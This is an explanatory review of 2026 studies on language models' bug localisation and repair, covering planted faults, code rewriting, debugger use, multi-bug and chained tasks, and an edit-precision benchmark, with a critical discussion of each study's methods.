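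- a wrong arithmetic operator, such as a minus in place of a plus

Each model received the faulty program and the description and had to give the number of the faulty line. Haroon and colleagues kept only the tasks that at least one model solved, to remove those whose descriptions were too vague.

Even before any rewriting, the scores were low. On the Python programs, GPT-4o located 20 to 33% of the faults, depending on their type, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, located 32 to 59%. It reached 83% on one type of fault in Java, loops that run the wrong number of times, but every model's score on that type is a multiple of 1/24, so there may have been only 24 such programs.

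Haroon and colleagues took faults that a model had located, rewrote the programs around them, and asked the same model to find them again without any record of its earlier answer. In 78% of cases, the model named the wrong line. Models found 29% of the faults again when variables had misleading names, 26% when the programs contained misleading comments, and 20% when they contained added dead code, which never runs or has no effect. In Java, changing only the order of the functions lowered accuracy by 83%.

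For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 located a fault in a program that places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. The fault made a loop stop one row early, so the program missed some diagonal attacks. The researchers then renamed the main function "howManyQueens", renamed the board "final_result", and added a comment that misdescribed the checking function. After these changes, Claude instead identified a line that adds an entry to the list of solutions as the fault.

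Haroon and colleagues conclude that models' reasoning about code depends on features unrelated to what the code does. The evidence supports some dependence, but the 78% is hard to interpret because the study rewrote only programs in which the model had already found the fault once. Suppose a model finds a certain fault in half of its attempts. If it succeeds the first time, it will still fail half the time in the second round, even if the code is unchanged. The paper doesn't report a retest on the unchanged programs, which would have shown how much of the 78% comes from this effect.

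Miscounting is another possible cause. The researchers scored the line number each model returned, and they don't mention printing line numbers next to the code. Without printed numbers, a model that recognizes the faulty line in a 250-line program can still give the wrong number, and added dead code makes counting harder. Miscounting could also help explain why 56% of the faults that models located were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% in the last. Haroon and colleagues attribute that pattern to models losing track of the context in long inputs, which is also plausible.

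They also don't report testing whether the original programs worked or whether each planted fault changed what the program did. If an original program already contained a bug, a model could name a faulty line and still get no credit.

### Nearly every fault in October 2026

Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, combined planted faults and rewriting in a more carefully checked experiment. They drew 150 Python solutions at random from a collection of LeetCode puzzles, 50 each from the easy, medium and hard groups. Into each solution they tried to plant five faults, one at a time:

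- a number that is off by one
- a wrong arithmetic operator
- a logic mistake, such as a wrong comparison or an extra "not"
- a wrong variable
- a fixed value, such as 0, in place of the result a function should return

They kept a fault only if it made the program fail at least one of its tests. This left 610 faults in 144 programs.

They then rewrote each faulty program in five ways. The program below, simplified from one of their examples, should find the largest profit from buying a stock and selling it later. The variable `low` holds the lowest price so far. The fault is the plus sign, which should be a minus.

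```
for price in prices:
    best = max(best, price + low)
    low = min(low, price)
```

One kind of rewriting splits each calculation into steps:

```
for price in prices:
    step1 = price + low
    step2 = max(best, step1)
    best = step2
    step3 = min(low, price)
    low = step3
```

A rewritten program entered the experiment only if it passed three checks. The correct program, rewritten in the same way, still had to pass all its tests. The faulty version had to fail at the same point in the tests as it did before the rewriting. Finally, restoring the original expression had to make every test pass. This left 3,022 rewritten programs, each with a fault whose location was certain.

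The three models were Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, both from OpenAI, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8, an open model. Daxerer and colleagues gave each model the puzzle's description and the faulty program with numbered lines, told it that the program contained one planted bug, and asked for the line most likely to hold it. The models did not see the tests or any sign of how the program failed. The researchers ran every model twice on each program in each of three tool settings, for 65,376 runs in total between October 6 and 14, 2026.

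Without tools, Luna 6 located 98.2% of the faults in the original programs, Qwen 3.8 located 98.8% and Sol 6.1 located 99.9%. In the rewritten programs, they located 96.7%, 97.9% and 99.9%, respectively. The typical program had only 12 to 14 lines before rewriting, but a random guess would still be right only about 8% of the time.

Most of the rewriting made little difference. Replacing every variable name with a single letter, splitting up calculations, or adding dead code and distracting comments changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, even though the added code made the typical program five times as long. Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 lost 2 to 4 points when the rewriting replaced ordinary loops with a more roundabout form or put double negations around conditions. The double negation turned a test such as "if x is greater than 3" into "if it is not the case that x is not greater than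 3".

When the models were wrong under these two kinds of rewriting, they often picked a condition with a double negation. Luna 6 gave 116 wrong answers, 91 of them about faults that it had located in both runs on the original program. It picked such a condition in 71% of those 91 answers, and the share for Qwen 3.8 was 68%. These conditions make up only 4 to 8% of the lines. They were a reasonable guess, since an extra "not" is a common planted fault and the instructions said that there was one fault. Daxerer and colleagues suggest checking for a pattern like this when scores fall on rewritten code, before concluding that the models had relied on familiar code.

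Scores also depend on how answers are graded. When rewriting spread a faulty statement over several lines, Daxerer and colleagues accepted any of those lines. If they had accepted only the exact line with the planted change, Luna 6's score on rewritten programs would have been 89.4% instead of 96.7%, and Qwen 3.8's would have been 96.4%. To see which rule was fairer, they checked the explanations for 135 of the answers that only the looser rule accepted. In 133 of them, the model had described the right fault. The strict rule would have counted these correct diagnoses as failures, which is a reason to suspect that exact matching lowered some scores in the earlier studies too.

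This result differs sharply from the 78% loss in Haroon and colleagues' study, even though both studies added dead code and changed variable names. Daxerer and colleagues point to the older models, the much longer programs, and the practice of rewriting only the programs that a model had already solved. The two studies have no model in common, so there is no way to tell how much each difference contributed.

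### What a debugger added

A debugger pauses a running program so that the user can step through it and inspect its variables. Earlier agents often had trouble using one. Daxerer and colleagues cite a study in which direct access to Python's debugger cut an agent's repair rate from 67.9% to 25.7%.

In the second setting of their own experiment, the models had a debugger and could run short scripts, for instance to try the program on an input of their choice. Using these tools was optional. In the third setting, the models had the same tools, but the instructions also told them to gather evidence by running the program before they answered. The table shows the results on the rewritten programs.

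| Model | Tools | Faults located | Seconds per run | Dollars per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | None | 96.7% | 7.5 | 0.32 |
| Luna 6 | Optional | 98.2% | 6.4 | 0.38 |
| Luna 6 | Encouraged | 98.8% | 47.0 | 1.60 |
| Qwen 3.8 | None | 97.9% | 66.4 | 7.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 | Optional | 99.1% | 245.0 | 18.92 |
| Qwen 3.8 | Encouraged | 99.2% | 350.4 | 26.06 |
| Sol 6.1 | None | 99.9% | 5.2 | 3.41 |
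| Sol 6.1 | Optional | 99.9% | 15.0 | 5.30 |
| Sol 6.1 | Encouraged | 99.9% | 39.9 | 13.98 |

Encouraging the models to use the tools removed 63% of Luna 6's remaining errors and 61% of Qwen 3.8's. The gains were largest on the programs with double negations, probably because running the program shows that the suspicious condition works as intended. On the original programs, which had fewer errors to remove, Luna 6 gained 0.7 points, and Qwen 3.8's gain of 0.3 points could be due to chance. Sol 6.1 had almost no room to improve.

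The models used 15 to 27 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text they read and write) as they did without tools, took 5 to 8 times as long, and cost 3 to 5 times as much. The extra cost was small in dollars. Encouraging Luna 6 added $1.28 per 1,000 runs and helped it locate about 21 more faults, or about 6 cents per additional fault. For Qwen 3.8, the cost was about $1.40 per additional fault. The extra time could matter more to someone waiting for an answer.

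When the tools were optional, the models used the debugger in only 0.2 to 6.2% of runs on rewritten programs. More often, they ran a script or answered from the code alone. Sol 6.1 ran scripts without the debugger in 98% of these runs, although it was almost always right without running any. Luna 6 used no tools in 88% of its runs and still did 1.5 points better than when it had no tools available. In an exploratory breakdown, about half of that gain came from runs in which it used no tools, so running code can't explain that half.

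The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the debugger from that of running the program, because the models in the third setting had access to both. They also had different instructions and more turns to think. But if they could keep most of the benefit while almost never using the debugger, the improvement on code this short probably came from running the program.

Weaker models seem to gain more from these tools. For a 2026 master's thesis (summarized in Daxerer et al.), Daxerer tested how well models could repair 16 LeetCode programs he had made hard to read. Optional tools raised Qwen 3.6's success rate from 78.0% to 94.8%, but GPT-5.4's only from 91.3% to 91.7%.

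### What the near-perfect scores leave out

The three studies compared in the table differ in ways that make it impossible to say how much of the rise from under 50% to over 98% comes from better models.

| | DSDBench, single-bug programs | Haroon and colleagues | Daxerer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | 65 lines on average in the full benchmark | 250 lines on average | 12 to 14 lines for a typical original program |
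| Evidence that the fault is real | The program crashes | At least one model located it | A test fails, and passes once the fault is removed |
| What counts as correct | The exact line | The exact line | Any line of the faulty statement |
| Newest model | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sol 6.1 |

A LeetCode description specifies exactly what a program should do and gives examples of inputs with their correct outputs. The code is self-contained, so it doesn't depend on a data file that the model can't see. Much everyday software has no such description, so a reader has to infer what the programmer intended before deciding whether a line is wrong.

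The models were also told that there was exactly one fault. They could therefore choose the most suspicious line without judging whether it was suspicious enough to report, as a person reviewing new code must. None of the three studies included correct programs, so they don't show how often a model would report a fault that isn't there. The double negations suggest that this could be a real problem, since the models reported harmless lines that looked odd.

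Familiarity may have helped as well. The puzzles date from before July 2024, and their solutions are public, so a model may remember a correct solution and look for the place where the program differs from it. Rewriting the program doesn't prevent this, because the model can still recognize the puzzle from its unchanged description. Daxerer and colleagues acknowledge this, so they treat their results as measuring sensitivity to particular kinds of rewriting, not to unfamiliar code in general. Comparing code with a remembered solution can find a bug in a standard algorithm, but it doesn't help with a program that nobody has written before.

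Each fault changed one expression on one line. Daxerer and colleagues note that four of their five fault types match patterns that account for a quarter of the 73,013 Python bugs in an earlier collection. The experiment did not include faults that involve several statements, or several files in a large system.

*SemLoc* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes conditions that a correct program should satisfy, and the system checks them while the program runs. On 809 real bugs, with models from September 2026 that included GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, the system's first answer was not significantly more accurate than that of a model that received the same information and answered directly. But the checks helped show which answers to trust. Tests confirmed two thirds of the system's first answers, and 93.6% of those confirmed answers were right. Between about 62% and 96% of all first answers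 were therefore right, depending on how many of the unconfirmed answers were correct. Even the upper figure is lower than the score of any of the three models on the short puzzle programs without tools.

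## What happens when several bugs sit in the same program?

Most evaluations of bug-finding use programs with a single known bug, but real software usually has several. *Mining Bug Repositories for Multi-Fault Programs* (2024) warns that bugs in the same program can interact and hide one another, which makes them harder to find and repair. To count them, the researchers ran tests for later bugs on earlier versions of the same projects. The published version of the study reports an average of 9.2 bugs per version across 311 versions of Java projects, and 18.6 per version across 501 versions of Python projects.

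Suppose the warmest-day function also has a mistake on its last line, so that it looks up the day before the right one:

```
1  def warmest_day(temps, names):
2      best = 0
3      day = None
4      for i in range(len(temps)):
5          if temps[i] > best:
6              best = temps[i]
7              day = i
8      return names[day - 1]
```

The function now returns Monday instead of Tuesday for the warm week of 3, 8 and 5, and it still crashes for the freezing week of −4, −1 and −6. Starting `best` at minus infinity correctly repairs line 2, but the function then returns Monday for the freezing week too. Both tests still fail, so someone who judges the repair by them might undo it.

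Repairs that work separately can also fail together. If line 2 were the only mistake, you could fix it by starting `best` at the first temperature and `day` at 0. If line 8 were the only mistake, you could fix it by storing `i + 1` instead of `i` on line 7. With both changes, the function passes both tests but fails on a week of 8, 5 and 3. `day` stays at 0, so line 8 looks up entry −1, which in Python means the last entry, and the function returns Wednesday although Monday was warmest.

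Success can fall for three reasons as bugs are added: every repair has to succeed, the model has to find more causes from one set of failing tests, and one repair can interfere with another. Simple arithmetic predicts how much of the drop comes from needing every repair to succeed.

### How large a drop to expect

If a model repairs bug i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, it repairs all N bugs with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N, or p^N if every bug has the same probability p. A model that fixes 90% of single bugs should therefore fix both bugs in 81% of pairs and all three in 73% of triples, even if the bugs don't interact.

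The p^N baseline can be too low if hard bugs tend to occur together. For example, suppose a model fixes every bug in half of all projects and 64% of bugs in the other half. Its average fix rate p is 82%, so p² is 67%. But if both bugs in a pair always come from the same project, it will fix both in (1 + 0.64²)/2, or 70%, of cases. A model that only matches p^N may therefore still do worse on combined bugs than on the same bugs separately.

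Multi-bug scores on DSDBench are low, but not clearly below this baseline. Nine of the ten models that Yang and colleagues tested in full found all the cause lines more often than p^N predicts for a program with the average number of bugs.

### CodeWalk

*CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, October 2026) tested coding agents on real bugs, first one at a time and then in groups of two or three. The bugs come from two collections of problems that developers had reported and fixed in public Python projects. For each bug, the collections include the code containing it, the developers' fix, and tests that fail before the fix and pass after it.

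They linked two bugs if the developers' fixes changed the same file. Each group started with one bug and grew by repeatedly adding another, chosen at random from those linked to any bug already in the group. For each group, they took the code from before the earliest fix, when none of the bugs should have been fixed yet, and added the tests for all of the bugs.

A group became a task only if it passed two checks:

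- The tests for each bug had to fail on the combined program. This excluded groups in which one of the bugs didn't exist yet in the older code.
- All the tests had to pass once the researchers applied all the developers' fixes. This showed that a joint repair was possible.

Among the candidates, 74% of single bugs, 25% of pairs and 11% of triples passed, which gave 200 single bugs, 200 pairs and 168 triples. There were only 15 groups of four, too few for a reliable test.

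One pair of bugs comes from python-tabulate, a library that prints data as text tables. When the user hides a table's row labels, the library still adds the label column's name, if it has one, to the headers, so the headers don't line up with their columns. The other bug appears when the user asks to use the first row of an empty table as headers. The library should return nothing, but it generates headers. The developers fixed both bugs in the same function. One fix checks whether the labels are visible before adding their column's name, and the other uses an empty list of headers when there is no first row.

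Each model worked as a coding agent. It received a list of failing tests and a warning that there might be more than one bug, but no description or count of the bugs. It solved a task if all the listed tests passed at the end. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, next to the p^N prediction.

| Model | One bug | Two bugs, predicted | Two bugs, actual | Three bugs, predicted | Three bugs, actual |
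|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100.0 | 100 | 86.5 | 100 | 78.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 82.0 | 67 | 61.5 | 55 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5 | 19 | 17.5 | 8 | 6.5 |

For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the need to get every repair right explains almost the whole drop. Kimi-K3 did worse than predicted, but the prediction is uncertain because it comes from 200 single bugs. Allowing for that uncertainty, the shortfall on pairs could easily be chance, and the 12-point shortfall on triples is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

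The evidence from GPT-5.6-Sol is much stronger. It solved all 200 bugs when given them one at a time, which would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 98.5%. Even at that rate, it should have solved about 97% of pairs and 96% of triples. It failed 27 pairs and 36 triples, far more than chance would produce if the bugs in those groups were like the ones it had solved individually.

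### Did the repairs disturb each other?

Fang and colleagues call a failure an interference error if the model fixed every bug in the group separately but failed to fix them together. Interference errors made up 8% of Qwen3.5-9B's failures, 39% of Kimi-K3's and 100% of GPT-5.6-Sol's. They conclude that models that can fix the bugs individually fail mainly because the bugs are combined, rather than because each bug is difficult.

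GPT-5.6-Sol solved every bug when it appeared alone, so any failure on a group of those bugs was by definition an interference error. The 100% therefore gives no information beyond the scores in the table.

The other two percentages could come from luck. A model with an 82% chance of fixing any bug on any attempt, whose repairs never affect each other, would fail on about 33% of pairs. Its separate attempts at the same bugs would be independent of those failures, so in 67% of the failed pairs it would have fixed both bugs separately. All of these would count as interference errors, even without any interference. For triples, the figure would be 55%. Kimi-K3's actual 39% is below both. The same calculation for Qwen3.5-9B gives 19% for pairs and 8% for triples, against an actual 8%. Luck would produce fewer such errors than this because real bugs differ in difficulty, but only repeated attempts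 at the same bugs could show how many.

Agents' results vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a set of real software problems. An agent's overall success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason et al.'s analysis implies that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs. Variation of this size could account for Kimi-K3's shortfall on pairs, but not for GPT-5.6-Sol's drop of 21 points on triples.

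A more serious problem is that many of the pairs and triples probably include a bug that the models never tried alone. The groups contain 904 places for bugs, while the single-bug test had only 200 tasks, though the same bug can appear in several groups. Fang and colleagues counted interference errors only in groups where they had a separate result for every bug, and they don't give the number of such groups. In the remaining groups, GPT-5.6-Sol may have faced some bugs that it couldn't fix even alone.

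The code may also have differed. A single-bug task normally uses the version of the project from just before that bug's fix, while a group uses the version from before the earliest fix. It isn't clear whether the single-bug attempts used the group's version. If they didn't, a model may have fixed a bug in newer code and failed on the same bug in older code for reasons unrelated to the other bugs.

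Every run had the same limits of 100 turns, 25 minutes and $1.50 in model costs, whether the task had one bug or three. With three bugs, that is an average of 33 turns, about 8 minutes and 50 cents for each. The agents could run all the listed tests, so with enough time they could have noticed when one repair undid another and tried again. Running out of budget could therefore plausibly explain some of the failures, but the paper doesn't report how many repair runs reached a limit. Tripling the budget for three-bug tasks would show how many failures were due to the limits.

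Grading also affects the count, because Fang and colleagues checked only the tests for the listed bugs, not the rest of the project's tests. A repair that damaged an unrelated feature still counted as a success, so all the scores are higher than they would be under the usual rule. This grading could also exaggerate interference between bugs. For example, an agent might fix one bug with a crude change that breaks another part of the program. The repair passes if that bug is the only one listed, but fails if the tests for other listed bugs cover the broken part, even though the repair is faulty in both cases.

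In one CodeWalk task, the model reads two Java programs and decides whether they behave the same way. It edits nothing, so repairs can't interfere with each other. CodeWalk makes the programs longer by chaining together several pairs of small functions. When every pair was equivalent, GPT-5.6-Sol was right on 97.7% of single pairs, 80.5% of chains of two and 45.8% of chains of ten. If it had judged each pair independently, it should have been right on about 95% of chains of two and 79% of chains of ten. These predictions are rough because the single-pair rate comes from about 43 examples, but the results suggest that combining problems may make them harder even when the model edits nothing.

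The safest reading is that GPT-5.6-Sol was worse at fixing groups of bugs than its single-bug score predicts, for several reasons that the experiment can't separate. Despite its name, "interference error" covers causes the model never found and runs that ended too soon, as well as repairs that conflicted with each other.

### Training on combined bugs

Fang and colleagues also used their tasks to train Qwen3.5-9B. The model attempted each training task eight times, and they trained it on at most one successful attempt per task. They began with single bugs, then added pairs and finally triples. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on 53 tasks from projects not used in training.

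| Training tasks | One bug | Two bugs | Three bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 18.3 | 7.4 |
| Single bugs | 63.4 | 42.7 | 8.7 |
| Single bugs and pairs | 65.0 | 46.3 | 11.5 |
| Single bugs, pairs and triples | 66.9 | 52.4 | 12.5 |

Training on single bugs brought most of the improvement on programs with one or two bugs, but almost none on programs with three. Adding the combined tasks raised the scores for one, two and three bugs by another 3.5, 9.7 and 3.8 points, respectively. Some of this gain may come from more training rather than from the combinations, because each stage continued from the model produced by the previous one. The 53 tasks also cover all three bug counts, so each score is based on few distinct problems, even with eight attempts at each.

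The three-bug result looks worse against the p^N baseline. Before training, the baseline predicted 9% on triples, close to the model's actual 7.4%. After full training, it predicted 30%, but the model scored 12.5%. On pairs, the trained model beat the predicted 45%, which can happen if hard bugs tend to occur together. As the model got better at fixing single bugs, it began to fall well short of the baseline on triples, much as the stronger models did.

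### Fixing bugs one after another

Programmers often fix bugs one after another, building on code they have already changed. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects, grouped into 100 chains. Of these chains, 97 have three bugs. Bugs in the same chain affect overlapping files, functions or classes.

Unlike in CodeWalk, the agent received a written description of one bug at a time, which removes much of the difficulty of finding several causes at once. It also had a separate limit of 100 turns and 30 minutes for each bug. Jin and colleagues compared two conditions. In one, the agent started each bug from code in which the developers had already fixed the earlier bugs. In the other, it started from the code as its own earlier repairs had left it, even if those repairs had failed.

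They kept only chains in which Qwen3.7-Max had fixed more than half of the bugs when starting from the developers' code. This removed chains that were too hard for reasons unrelated to the earlier repairs. For four of the seven models, the table shows the percentage of bugs fixed at each position in the three-bug chains, averaged over three ways of managing the agent's working text.

| Model | Starting code | Bug 1 | Bug 2 | Bug 3 |
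|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Developers' fixes | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Its own repairs | 62.5 | 40.5 | 28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Developers' fixes | 60.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Its own repairs | 60.0 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Developers' fixes | 60.1 | 63.9 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Its own repairs | 59.8 | 36.1 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Developers' fixes | 44.3 | 48.8 | 53.3 |
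| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Its own repairs | 44.7 | 24.7 | 15.1 |

The models fixed far fewer of the later bugs when they started from their own repairs than when they started from the developers' code. The later bugs weren't harder in themselves, since the models fixed more of them than of the first bugs when they had the developers' code to start from.

Most of this drop could come from earlier bugs that the agent never fixed, rather than from successful repairs with harmful side effects. Suppose GPT-5.5 could fix a later bug only if it had fixed all the earlier ones, and otherwise did as well as it does on the developers' code. It would then fix 44% of second bugs (62.5% × 70.4%) and 33% of third bugs, compared with its actual scores of 40.5% and 28.2%.

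Jin and colleagues also looked at individual failures, calling a failure a chain error if the model fixed the same bug when it started from the developers' code. In one of the three setups, 318 of 663 failures on later bugs (48%) were chain errors. Like the interference count, this count may include differences due to luck, because an agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. The first bug in each chain is the same task in both conditions, so counting how often the two results differ on first bugs would show how often this happens. Jin and colleagues report the average scores for first bugs but not how often the results differ.

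Among chain errors that could be traced to a file both repairs should have changed, the earlier repair had changed too little about nine times as often as it had made unnecessary changes. In the dataclasses-jsonschema project, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to the second bug only with a script that reproduced the problem. It left the faulty library file unchanged, then failed on the third bug, which involved the same file. In the DSPy project, GPT-5.5 responded to the second bug by changing a file unrelated to the developers' fix. Its repair of the third bug changed the same file, and four tests that had passed before began to fail.

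The tests account for some of the failures. In the MONAI project, an agent changed the two files named in a bug report, but the developers had also reorganized three others as part of their fix. A later test failed because it relied on that reorganization. A programmer with the same bug report might not have made those changes either. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that nobody could infer from the earlier reports.

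Keeping the full conversation from earlier bugs, including dead ends, made little difference. On average, the models fixed 36.5% of bugs without it and 36.9% with it. GPT-5.5 was an exception, improving from 42.2% to 46.8%. Remembering an earlier repair may help an agent understand the current code, but it doesn't correct the repair if it was wrong.

The size of the drop is less certain than the main results suggest. Across all models and setups, Jin and colleagues report that agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when starting from the developers' code and 36.5% when starting from their own. But their breakdown by source, which should cover the same runs, shows much smaller drops. Weighted by the number of chains, its figures average about 57% and 50%. The 663 failures are also too few to match the main results, which would require about 900 for that setup.

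These figures can't all describe the same set of runs. In the main results, every combination of model and setup did worse on its own code, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. *EvoClaw* also found a decline in longer development work. Across 12 models, scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% on sequences where each task built on earlier work.

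## Do models repair faulty code or rewrite it?

Tests check what a finished program does, so passing them doesn't show whether a model changed only the faulty lines (targeted repair) or rewrote much or all of the program (regeneration).

Changing two lines is enough to fix both bugs in the warmest-day function, which started `best` at 0 and looked up `day - 1`. The version below also fixes them, but it changes or adds ten lines, marked with a star.

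```
   def warmest_day(temps, names):
*      if not temps:
*          raise ValueError("no temperatures")
*      if len(temps) != len(names):
*          raise ValueError("lists differ in length")
*      best = float("-inf")
       day = None
*      for index, value in enumerate(temps):
*          if value > best:
*              best = value
*              day = index
*      return names[day]
```

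Both repairs pass the tests for the warm week and the freezing week. But if another part of the software calls the function with all seven day names but only the first three temperatures, the two-line repair returns the warmest of those three days, while the ten-line repair stops with an error. A reviewer would have to read all ten lines, and know how the rest of the software uses the function, to notice this.

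Developers find smaller repairs easier to review. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of repairs that passed the same tests. In 94.8% of the cases where a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair had less unnecessary editing. Unnecessary edits probably do more harm in a large codebase, where more code can depend on behavior that no test covers.

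### The Precise Debugging Benchmark

In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (PDB), first released in April 2026, Zhu, Chai and colleagues measured how much of each repair was necessary. They took correct solutions from BigCodeBench, whose tasks use many software libraries, and LiveCodeBench, which contains programming-contest problems. They then had GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plant bugs in these solutions.

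To create a single-line bug, the model had to add, delete or modify one line. The researchers told it what type of mistake to make, such as a faulty check or a problem with a library, and kept the bug only if the program then failed its tests.

To create a multi-line bug, the model changed a block of two to four adjacent lines. If some of those changes were harmless, restoring only part of the block would repair the program. To exclude such bugs, the researchers tried restoring every smaller set of the changed lines and kept the bug only if the program still failed each time.

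They then combined bugs within a program, either up to four single-line bugs at least three lines apart or up to three blocks at least five lines apart. They spaced the bugs to keep them independent, so that fixing one wouldn't change what the others needed. This produced 7,591 programs with single-line bugs. After testing nine models, they removed the 1,840 programs that at least seven models had repaired perfectly, which left 5,751.

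To score a repair, they match the model's edits to the bugs and check each bug separately. For bug i, they take the faulty program, put in the model's edit for that bug, and use the reference fixes for all the other bugs. Let Fᵢ be 1 if the resulting program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. With k bugs, bug recall is the share of bugs fixed:

recall = (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_k) / k

Edit precision is the share of edited lines that were needed. If the model edited L lines in total,

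precision = (F₁c₁ + F₂c₂ + … + F_k c_k) / L, where cᵢ = min(nᵢ, rᵢ + ε)

Here nᵢ is the smallest number of adjacent lines from the model's edit that still fixes bug i, and rᵢ is the number of lines in the reference fix. The tolerance ε, which is 2 for single-line bugs and 1 for multi-line bugs, allows for fixes slightly longer than the reference. A fix for a single-line bug can therefore earn credit for up to three lines if all of them are needed.

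In the ten-line edit above, five edited lines surround each bug. Both edits work, so F₁ and F₂ are 1 and recall is 2/2, or 100%. But one line in each group of five is enough to fix the bug, so precision is (1 + 1)/10, or 20%. If the second fix had needed three of its five lines, precision would be (1 + 3)/10, or 40%. It would also be 40% if the fix had needed all five, because each fix gets credit for at most three lines. The two-line repair scores 100% on both measures. A model that corrected only the first bug and changed nothing else would have 100% precision and 50% recall, and its program would fail the tests.

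An edit that fails to fix the bug earns no credit, so low precision can come from incorrect edits as well as unnecessary ones. Comparisons are therefore most informative between models with similar pass rates.

### Similar pass rates, different edits

The models' instructions were to fix only the bugs, make minimal edits, and not write a new solution from the problem description. The table shows the results, in percent, for five of the nine models on the 5,751 harder programs.

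| Model | Pass rate | Edit precision | Bug recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1 | 71.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3 | 65.8 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0 | 45.0 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1 | 39.7 | 71.7 |

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed almost the same share of tasks, but about 60% of GPT-5.1-Codex's edits earned no credit, compared with 28% of Claude's. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had the highest pass rate of all nine models and the second-lowest precision. Removing the easy programs lowered the scores, but GPT-5.1-Codex was also less precise than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 7,591 programs, at 50.3% compared with 78.1%.

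A later version of the benchmark added PDB-Wild, a set of multi-line bugs, some of them in whole software projects. Claude Opus 4.7 planted these bugs. The results include newer models.

| Model | Pass rate | Edit precision | Bug recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1 | 77.8 | 85.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3 | 60.9 | 83.0 |
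| GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6 | 37.1 | 59.1 |

GPT-5.5 was much more precise than GPT-5.1-Codex but still 17 points less precise than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had nearly the same pass rate. The models therefore still differed in precision on larger bugs.

### Free prompts, retries and test feedback

The high scores depended heavily on the instructions. On a sample of 500 tasks with single-line bugs, Zhu, Chai and colleagues removed the request for minimal edits and just asked the models to debug the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points, and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B scored less than 60%. Bug recall also fell substantially for every model.

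The models also got more chances on 500 tasks from the BigCodeBench part of the benchmark. In one setup, a model could revise a failed repair up to three times, with access to its earlier attempts. In another, it also received the tests and any error messages. Both setups raised pass rates and recall, but in most cases precision stayed the same or fell.

This probably means the edits grew. Each newly fixed bug adds to the credited lines, so fixing more bugs with edits of the same size should have raised precision. Test feedback often lowered precision compared with retrying without it. The models seem to have responded to failed tests by changing more code rather than using the failures to locate the bug.

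Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the most precise of the systems that received feedback, but its precision was only about 50%.

### What the unnecessary edits did

Zhu, Chai and colleagues inspected 240 imperfect repairs by hand. Among those that passed the tests and fixed every bug but contained unnecessary edits, they found:

- 66.8% also changed code that was already correct
- 13.7% used a correct fix that was longer than necessary
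- 9.8% added redundant checks
- 7.8% rewrote the whole solution
- 1.9% fixed real bugs that the reference solution had missed

Models in this group rarely regenerated the code completely. Far more often, they fixed the bug and changed some of the working code around it.

Unnecessary edits can also make a repair fail. Among failed repairs that contained at least some correct edits, 39.2% fixed all the original bugs but introduced new errors. Another 31.4% made no unnecessary edits but missed at least one bug, and 29.4% both missed bugs and made unnecessary or harmful edits. These percentages are consistent with 20, 16 and 15 cases out of 51. If that was the sample size, the 39.2% is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction, but it still suggests that a substantial share of these models' partly correct repairs failed because they broke code that had worked.

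### Could the larger repair be just as good?

A repair can be larger than the reference fix and still be correct. The researchers took 216 repairs that passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solution, and submitted them to LeetCode's own judging system, which uses a fuller set of hidden tests. LeetCode accepted 212 of them. The four rejected repairs had lower average precision than the accepted ones (25% against 45%), but four cases are too few to show that rewriting caused the errors.

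This suggests that on short, well-tested programs, the main drawback of a passing rewrite is the extra reviewing. Experts rated repairs from 1 to 5 on how targeted they were and how well they preserved the original intent, and their ratings largely agreed with the precision scores (rank correlation 0.72). Zhu, Lim and Kan also audited 100 passing repairs with large edits in their own study, and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. A large edit is therefore a good but imperfect sign that some of the changes were unnecessary.

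The scoring also misses some correct fixes. If a model moves and rewrites the relevant code, the matching procedure may fail to link its edit to the bug, which lowers both recall and precision. This happened often enough to show in the main results. When a program passes, the model has fixed every bug the tests detect, so true recall can't be lower than the pass rate. But measured recall was 4.4 points below the pass rate for GPT-5.1-Codex and 7.8 points below for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking.

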